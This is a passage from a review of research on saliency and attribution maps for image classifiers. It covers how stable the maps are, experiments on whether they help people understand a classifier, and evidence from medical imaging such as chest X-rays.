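They recommend defining the task precisely and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a classifier uses a feature, one can try many values of that feature and record the outputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature. If some change of up to δ alters the output by at least ε, then n random trials detect this with a probability of at least

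1 - (1 - 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give 1 - 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten pixels. This approach therefore works better for testing a specific suspicion than for an open-ended search. Someone who suspects that a husky classifier uses snow can edit the snow and check the output, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source text in the horse photographs.

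### Small changes that alter the map

The converse test compares the maps for two nearly identical images that the model classifies in the same way. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 ImageNet photographs by amounts too small to see. The predicted class stayed the same, but the maps from the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients changed a lot. In one photograph of a truck, a deliberately chosen change moved the highlights to a cloud.

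Even after random changes, the maps shared less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scored pixels with the originals. A viewer would probably notice less difference than this figure suggests, because the random changes, unlike the deliberately chosen ones, didn't substantially alter the maps' overall shape. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

The plateau model shows how this can happen. As its input increases from 0.99 to 1.01, its output rises only from 0.99 to 1, but its gradient drops from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 also rises only from 0.99 to 1, because it averages the gradient over the whole path from the baseline to the input. A deep network has many points where the gradient jumps like this, and an image has many pixels, so tiny changes to each pixel can add up to a large effect on the gradient.

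Each gradient map correctly describes the network at its own image, and the maps differ because the network responds differently at two nearly identical points. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the methods are broken. A doctor who sees the highlights move between two indistinguishable scans would still have reason to doubt either map as a guide to the disease.

Sometimes a map has to change abruptly to be useful. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) gives the example of a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. Let x be the person's average brightness minus the background's. The website computes x² and accepts the picture if the result is at least 1. The user can change x by at most 1.2.

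A useful score must be positive at x = 0.5, where only brightening the person relative to the background can help, and negative at x = -0.5, where only darkening the person can help. If the score changes continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere between them, and there it wouldn't show the user which change to make, even though the user could still fix the picture. Fokkema and colleagues prove more generally that for some models, no attribution method can both vary continuously and always point to a change that achieves what the user wants. They suggest giving the user several options instead of one map.

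### Whether instability belongs to the method or the model

Recent papers disagree about whether unstable maps are the fault of the method or the network. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests of map stability partly measure the network's weaknesses instead of the method's. They propose comparing maps only for similar images with similar logits. On three image collections, their measure ranked the methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks, while older measures changed the order. A measure of the method alone should be consistent in this way, but consistency doesn't prove that the order is right.

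*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows that, for a simple one-layer model, the stability of both the plain gradient and integrated gradients depends on the size of the model's weights and how sharply its activation function bends. The paper therefore changes the network's training and smooths its feature maps instead of changing the attribution method.

Changing only the attribution method can also help keep maps stable. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, go from a baseline to the image in steps and divide the change in output at each step among the pixels, using weights that depend on the gradient. When the image changes slightly, the map changes both because the output changes differently along the path and because the weights divide that change differently. A setting called the temperature makes the weights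 more even, which reduces the second effect.

On the same networks, this method was on average about 47 times as stable as the next best. Part of this gain may only reflect smaller scores, because two of the three stability measures don't adjust for the size of the scores. With ResNet101, the method was over 100 times as stable as the next best by one of those two measures, but only about 12 times as stable by the measure that does adjust for size. In removal tests, it did about as well as the strongest older methods.

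At a very high temperature, every pixel would get the same weight, and the map would be perfectly stable but useless. Myana and colleagues themselves warn that stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) makes the same point for classifiers that recognize AI-generated pictures. In its tests, a constant map scored a perfect 0.00 for instability, while three gradient-based methods scored 0.91 to 1.09.

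*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) presents a method which guarantees that the certified map stays the same under any change to the image smaller than a set size. This rules out the kind of disruption Ghorbani and colleagues demonstrated, but a certified map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, studied how maps change when training continues, rather than when the image changes. They compared maps of chest X-rays from an early and a late stage of training, using only images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows how much the highlighted areas overlapped, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), for two relatives of Grad-CAM:

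| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++, so it makes little sense to call a network's explanations stable without naming the method. But ResNet50V2 was the least stable with both methods, which suggests that some of the difference comes from the network. Low overlap isn't necessarily a fault here, because continued training may have changed what the network relies on.

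How stable a map should be depends on its purpose. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, analysed how much maps vary between networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data. Their mathematical bounds suggest that adding more noise in SmoothGrad reduces this variation but can take the map further from the plain gradient, and their experiments showed the same trade-off. They recommend stability for researchers who use maps to study a disease, since a finding should not depend on which scans were in the training set. An engineer looking for the cause of one network's mistake needs a map of that particular network, including its quirks.

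## Experiments with people who use the maps

The third premise of the comparative claim is that a person can do some task better with a map than without one. Most experiments on this use one of three tasks, and each task needs its own control:

- Predicting the model: participants study images with the model's answers, then predict its answers for new images. A control group learns from the same images and answers without maps. The final test should also leave out the maps, because a map might give away the answer.
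- Judging an answer: participants decide whether the model's answer for an image is right. A control group sees the same answer without a map. It helps to count wrong answers that people believed separately from right answers that they rejected, as *Believing without Seeing* (2025) does for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words.
- Spotting a bias: participants decide whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as snow. They also need to see maps of a sound model, since otherwise a person who suspects every model would get a perfect score.

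In all three tasks, some participants can also see maps from a program that ignores the classifier. If those maps help just as much, the benefit doesn't come from information about the classifier.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments and interview studies. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The figures total more than 100% because many studies found different effects under different conditions. Benefits were more common when people had to work out what the model was doing than when they had to classify the image themselves.

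### Predicting the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 crowd workers for three prediction tasks and analysed the responses of about 240 people per task. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted which of two answers it would give for each of seven new images, shown without maps. They repeated this twice with other images.

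In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. Half of its answers were wrong, so participants couldn't do well just by recognizing the animals. In the last round, participants who had learned with Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for those who had learned without maps. The second task used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused.

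The table shows accuracy with maps divided by accuracy without them, averaged over the three rounds. A value of 1 means no benefit.

| Maps seen while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a program that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
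| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The benefit was statistically significant for Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad in the first task, and for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients in the second. No method helped with the foxes. The maps that didn't depend on the classifier made little difference in any task, so the benefit of the real maps didn't come only from people looking more carefully.

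Colin and colleagues think the maps didn't help with the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier used but not what it detected there. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar. This fits their explanation, but with only three tasks, another difference between them could have produced the same pattern.

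Even a correct map may not be enough. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used line graphs instead of photographs so participants couldn't rely on recognizing objects. In each graph, one peak or dip, surrounded by random ones, determined a simulated AI's answer. A heatmap marked where to look, but the researchers shifted it sideways by different amounts for different groups. The 200 participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

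| Overlap of heatmap and correct region | Correct predictions | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70%. A moderately wrong heatmap was therefore almost useless in this experiment. Perfect heatmaps helped only some participants, who did very well while others stayed near chance. How accurate a heatmap must be to help may be different for photographs, where people have other clues.

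### Judging whether an answer is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay users saw photographs with a classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Some also saw a map, and others saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. One of the map methods, Extremal Perturbation, searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class's score. The percentages of correct decisions were:

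| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the main object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another, but showing people similar photographs worked significantly better than showing them Grad-CAM maps. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs, while Grad-CAM maps made no significant difference.

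These results depend on the mix of images. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the photograph to fool the classifier. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right about 67% of the time, better than any group did on dog breeds. An explanation that makes people more willing to agree with the classifier does badly on such a mix, and Nguyen and colleagues found that most of the explanations did this.

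They also recalculated accuracy for unaltered photographs, weighting them by how often the classifier is right in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and people with maps reached up to 88.8%. However, the map that ignored the classifier improved accuracy about as much as the other maps, so the benefit probably didn't come from information about the classifier. On dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the rule (81.1%), and only people shown similar photographs did better (82.9%).

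In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments with 50 crowd workers each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a map for the classifier's prediction, but not the names of the species, and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With everyday photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

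Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. Participants clearly believed too many wrong predictions, but no group worked without maps, so the experiment can't show how much of that trust came from the maps. The researchers left out such a group because its members would have had nothing to base a decision on.

In a harder task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for bird images, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

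Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four classes the model had predicted. BagNet's maps show the exact contributions to each class's score, and the model always predicts the class whose map has the highest total, so the maps contain enough information to identify it. For birds, participants identified the predicted class only 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, apparently because they couldn't compare the totals by eye.

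Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones.

### Whether automatic scores predict human benefit

A method that does well on removal or localization tests doesn't reliably help people more. Nguyen and colleagues compared three localization scores, which measure how well a map matches a box that people drew around the object, with the accuracy of people who used the map. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between -0.12 and 0.07. The study used only images the classifier had labelled correctly, so it doesn't show whether maps with higher localization scores help people catch errors. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation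 between localization scores and people's confidence in a prediction.

In the experiments of Colin and colleagues, removal scores were also a poor guide to which methods helped people. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among the best on the deletion test. Simpler maps helped more in the husky task, but not clearly in the leaf task.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested 166 graduates in information technology. Participants looked at three photographs from an ImageNet class, each with its attribution map, estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six more images it would get right. Their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Yet guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven automatic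 measures, including deletion and localization. No group worked without maps, so the experiment ranks the methods but doesn't show whether any of them helped.

Kares and colleagues then compared each automatic measure with people's estimates, separately for each method. Of the 21 combinations of measure and method, 12 showed a statistically significant relation, but in seven of these a better automatic score went with worse estimates. Deletion and localization were the most promising measures, since better scores on each went with better estimates for two of the three methods. But the images came from only 12 classes, and the analysis did not account for some classes being harder to judge than others, so a few unusual classes could have produced some of these relations.

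This uncertainty matters because some researchers now train models to improve such scores. Gong and colleagues reward a vision-language model when more of its map falls inside a box that people drew around the relevant part of the image. Kares and colleagues found this kind of localization score promising, but Nguyen and colleagues found that localization had little relation to human accuracy. The training may still improve the model's answers, but a higher score is weak evidence that people will understand those answers better.

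### Newer experiments, and the trouble with ratings

Several recent experiments measure whether people like or recognize a map instead of whether it helps them with the model:

- For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification.
- In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people named an object from the part of the photograph that a map had selected.
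- In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the relevant parts of seven artworks and ranked seven maps of each.

People's ratings of the maps are a poor substitute for measuring their performance. The three groups in Kares and colleagues' experiment were equally satisfied and trusting, although their performance differed. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the heatmaps correlated with the people's own accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. If people can name an object from a fragment, the fragment is recognizable, but that may be because the map is plausible rather than faithful to the model.

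The 200 participants in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) had a more informative task. They saw maps of photographs containing at least two objects and guessed which text prompt had produced each map. People can't do this if a method produces much the same map for every object. The task tests whether people can tell what a map's target is, but not whether the map helps them predict or correct the model.

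*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about documents and marks the location of each answer with a rectangle. In one of the more encouraging results, participants could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and could often find the correct answer from the visual explanations alone. A likely reason is that people can read the marked text and check it, which most people can't do with a highlighted patch of fur.

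Other visual signals may also encourage misplaced trust. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the sharpness of a model's attention map is not a useful guide to whether the model's answer is correct, and advises against presenting sharpness to users as a sign of reliability.

### Crowd workers and engineers

Most participants in these experiments were new to the maps and had little time to learn. At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople. Sessions took five to eight minutes in Colin and colleagues' experiments, and about seven minutes for Grad-CAM in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Kares and colleagues gave participants more preparation, with written instructions, comprehension questions and two worked examples, but their sessions still averaged only 28 minutes.

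The tasks are also simpler than real work. People can recognize most everyday objects without help, so a map can improve their accuracy only a little. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because those methods' maps were too noisy to be useful, so their results cover only methods whose maps are fairly easy to read.

Defenders of attribution maps can reply that the maps are meant for engineers who debug models. Müller found that maps helped most consistently in experiments on spotting biases and faults. In interviews, professional developers said that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a model was using. In a realistic bug-finding task, AI experts relied on maps more than people with less experience did.

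This evidence is suggestive, but interviews can't show how many faults the developers would have found without maps. Some experts stopped looking once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples. Only about 6% of the studies Müller reviewed involved AI experts. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 machine learning researchers. Those given Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for those given similar photographs. But the groups were tiny, and the researchers were judging labels rather than debugging a model.

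Whether maps help people spot a bias depends on the map and the bias. In one experiment that Müller reviewed, people could tell from Grad-CAM maps that a classifier relied on an artifact, but did no better than chance with integrated gradients. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 crowd workers used maps to judge which of two concepts had mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The quality testers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* recommended some networks that relied on the background.

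### Which tasks the maps improve

These experiments best support the claim that a good map can make a classifier more interpretable when people use the map to predict the classifier's output or find a shortcut it uses. The map can help with these tasks as long as the evidence the classifier uses is in a distinct place and a person can recognize what is there. The snow behind a husky meets both conditions, but the subtle differences between two foxes do not.

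The experiments give little support to the claim that attribution maps help people judge whether a particular label is right. People who see a map often do no better than people who see only the label and the model's confidence, and similar training photographs sometimes help more than maps do.

Maps can also make a classifier more useful for teaching. In two studies that Müller reviewed, people who saw maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test without maps. These results don't show that the learners could predict the classifier's mistakes.

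## Evidence from medical imaging

Most participants in those experiments were laypeople looking at everyday photographs. In medicine, the people reading the maps are trained, and a misleading map can harm a patient. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, notes that few papers on medical image recognition omit saliency maps. The maps are attractive partly because doctors already know what disease looks like and where to expect it, so they can compare a map with their own knowledge. Radiologists can also outline an abnormality on a scan, which gives researchers something to measure the map against.

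Grote describes classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a classifier may fail at a hospital that takes its X-rays differently.

A radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, not what the classifier used. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a classifier may learn to detect the tube. A faithful map would highlight the tube, much of which lies outside the outline. Poolpol and colleagues warn in their breast MRI study that a map may also cover a lesion that the classifier ignored. Agreement with an outline therefore measures plausibility and is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

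### Four criteria for chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images, with outlines of any pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). The other has 14,863 images, with boxes around any pneumonia. The researchers trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 networks to detect each disease. Earlier sections describe seven of the methods. The eighth, XRAI, builds a map from whole image regions, starting with those that have the highest integrated gradients scores.

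They used four criteria:

- Localization: whether the highest-scored pixels lie inside the outline or box. If a map highlights 100 pixels and 60 of them are inside an outline of 200 pixels, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.3. The researchers calculated both at every possible cut-off and combined them into one score, which is 1 for a perfect map.
- Sensitivity to the weights: whether the map changes enough when random numbers replace all of the network's weights.
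- Repeatability: whether two Inception v3 networks, trained from different random starting weights, give similar maps.
- Reproducibility: whether Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 give similar maps.

They measured similarity with SSIM for the last three. For localization, they compared the maps with a network trained on the outlines or boxes themselves, and with the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images, which is the same picture for every patient.

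| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst map (integrated gradients with SmoothGrad) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline or box | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Dedicated localization network | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The dedicated networks were bound to have an advantage, because the classifiers had learned only whether the disease was present. Their success supports Arun and colleagues' recommendation to use them when a doctor needs to know where the disease is. The comparison with the average outline is stronger evidence against the maps, because only XRAI did significantly better than an outline that contains no information about the patient.

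The next table shows the diseases for which each method met a criterion. For repeatability and reproducibility, it uses the researchers' more lenient standard, an SSIM above 0.5.

| Method | Better than average outline | Sensitive to weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| SmoothGrad | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
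| Integrated gradients | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| Grad-CAM | neither | both | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | neither | both | pneumonia | neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | neither | both | both | pneumonia |
| XRAI | both | neither | both | pneumonia |

No method met all four criteria for either disease. Guided backpropagation passed the randomization test, although Adebayo and colleagues had found its bone-age maps almost identical for a trained and a random network. Arun and colleagues used a different standard, under which a method passed if randomizing the whole network changed its maps more than switching to another patient's X-ray did. This randomization included the lower layers, which guided backpropagation does depend on, so the result doesn't show that its maps respond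 to the upper layers.

A further comparison casts doubt on that pass. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients maps located pneumonia about as well with the random network as with the trained one, and the two SmoothGrad methods did better with the random network. Although the maps had changed, training had not made them any better at locating pneumonia.

Repeatability is harder to interpret, because two networks may learn to use different evidence. XRAI located disease best and was the most repeatable method, but it failed the randomization test for both diseases. This may be because its regions partly follow shapes in the X-ray, whatever the network has learned.

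### How the maps compare with radiologists

Radiologists also disagree about where an abnormality begins and ends, so a map cannot fairly be expected to match an outline perfectly. In a 2022 paper described in Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, Saporta and colleagues therefore measured human performance as well. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Three other radiologists then marked the same findings, and their agreement with the first two set the human benchmark. The researchers compared this benchmark with seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion.

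Grad-CAM was the best of the seven methods, but its average overlap with the outlines was 24% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a similar gap with newer networks. They counted a hit when the highest point of the map fell inside the outline. On 520 findings from the same benchmark, the hit rate was 57.5% for Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% on a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The DenseNet's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the hospital that supplied its training images, but hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time at two hospitals in Vietnam. Grad-CAM's coarseness may explain some of the misses, because the DenseNet's last layer has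 a 10-by-10 grid and each score therefore covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

Some of the gap probably comes from the classifier rather than the map. If a classifier misses a disease, a faithful map is unlikely to highlight it. On the X-rays from Stanford Hospital, the DenseNet's hit rate was 54.1% for all outlined findings but 68.7% for those it detected. Saporta and colleagues likewise found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the classifier was more confident. But the vision transformer showed the opposite pattern, with a hit rate of only 15.1% for the findings it detected. Chapagai and colleagues consider Grad-CAM a weak method for that network.

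Three-dimensional scans may be even harder for attribution maps. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports that a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of a 3D network. Only 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan, and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

### False reassurance about one patient

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that explanations like these offer false reassurance about individual patients, though they may be useful for studying a model in general. The argument, as Cinà, Röber and colleagues explain it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), is that users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back on intuition.

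Cinà and colleagues defend explanations in medicine but largely accept this criticism for images. When a map highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but the classifier may have responded to something else in the same place. They think the criticism is weaker for patient records, where a feature such as blood glucose has a clear meaning on its own.

Ghassemi's concern is partly about how people respond to advice. In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she described experiments in which experts rated medical advice as less reliable if they thought it came from an AI, but were influenced by it just as much. She also cited a study in which people were less likely to notice a model's obvious errors when they were shown its formula than when they were given no explanation. This is a difficulty for the comparative claim, since the formula showed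 exactly how the model weighed its inputs.

The usual reply is that explanations can still help people audit a model, a use Ghassemi herself recommends. An auditor can look at hundreds of maps and edit the images to test a suspicion, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse photographs. Cinà and colleagues add that developers could discard a clinically implausible model before testing it on patients. An audit can still miss a cue that nobody suspects, but an auditor has time to check what the maps suggest with experiments that a doctor with one patient and one map usually can't run.

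### Whether a map can warn of a wrong answer

If false reassurance is a real danger, maps for wrong answers should often look as sensible as maps for right ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this prediction on 25,554 X-rays from the training hospital in the United States, from Stanford and from the two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their networks reported were wrong, so a warning of likely errors would have been very useful.

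They scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the map's total score inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

For example, a map with 90% of its score inside a chest that covers 60% of the image has an enrichment of 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1.

The enrichment score was a poor indicator of which findings were wrong. In Vietnam, 56.6% of the DenseNet's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping the half in which the network was most confident reduced it to 42.1%. At the training hospital, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of wrong findings, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

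The researchers then combined enrichment with two measures of confidence, choosing the weights at the training hospital. This never improved the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the DenseNet in Vietnam, the score fell by 0.023 because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At the training hospital, after allowing for confidence, answers with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, but in Vietnam they were more often right.

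These maps did depend on the networks. Randomizing only the top layer reduced the rank correlation with the original maps to 0.03 for the DenseNet and -0.13 for the transformer. Because the DenseNet's last layers work like those of a CAM network, the scores in its Grad-CAM map add up exactly to the logit minus a constant, before the ReLU removes negative values. Even this exact account of where the evidence lay did not reveal the errors. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm, like a correct detection, comes from strong evidence for a disease, and that in both cases the evidence is in the chest.

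Enrichment is a crude summary because it shows only whether a map points to the chest. A radiologist could also judge whether the highlighted spot looks diseased, but the study had no human readers, so it can't show how well they would do.

### Clinicians working with and without maps

A map that exposed wrong answers would be valuable, because wrong advice has a large effect on doctors. In an experiment reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

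Senoner and colleagues (2024) compared doctors' performance with and without maps. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with maps than with the AI's answer alone. With maps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The maps may have worked well here because a lung lesion is in a definite place that a radiologist can inspect.

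*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* provides much weaker evidence. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. But some of the improvement may come from seeing the same images again. A map that marks a tumour also reveals that the AI found one, so the map's effect includes the effect of knowing the AI's answer.

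In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues deliberately used an AI that performed poorly on hospital images. In 2021, 40 radiographers and 54 students looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant gave an opinion, then saw a Grad-CAM map, and later saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at abnormal cases. The maps evidently did not help participants enough to use the AI's advice only when it was right.

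Other studies also give little sign that explanations protect doctors from bad advice:

- Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions.
- Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians. Although 88% thought it important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. The preferred explanation was a box around the abnormality together with a written report.

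The kind of explanation seems to matter, but studies disagree about which is best. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, showing similar cases or named medical concepts improved both opinions and performance. By contrast, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of features in the image than with explanations based on typical examples. The radiologists also became more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only if the advice is good.

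In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average score of the explanations they tried. One complained that the map highlighted the most obvious anatomy more than the neighbouring areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

A better explanation might encourage doctors to look at the scan again. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* recorded where people looked while they read chest X-rays with advice from an AI. When the advice was wrong, people given explanations designed for checking spent longer on the X-ray and looked back and forth between it and the advice more often. They also rejected wrong advice somewhat more often, but the researchers treat that result only as background to the eye-movement findings.

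### Legal requirements and guidance

Some explanation requirements are now law. Cinà and colleagues point to the transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act, and to the Medical Device Regulation, which together with international standards governs how manufacturers train the users of their devices. International guidance on trustworthy medical AI, cited by Chapagai and colleagues, has explainability as one of its six principles. A general transparency requirement doesn't mean that a device must display a heatmap. Researchers still disagree about whether current explanation methods belong in official standards.

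Cinà and colleagues say that regulators generally expect thorough testing of a device whether or not it provides explanations. Results from Chapagai and colleagues show why that testing has to include the hospital where doctors will use the device. Their DenseNet detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the training hospital but 0.8% at Stanford, because the cut-off score for reporting the condition did not suit the X-rays there. The network still ranked the X-rays fairly well, so adjusting the cut-off on a local sample could recover many of the missed cases.
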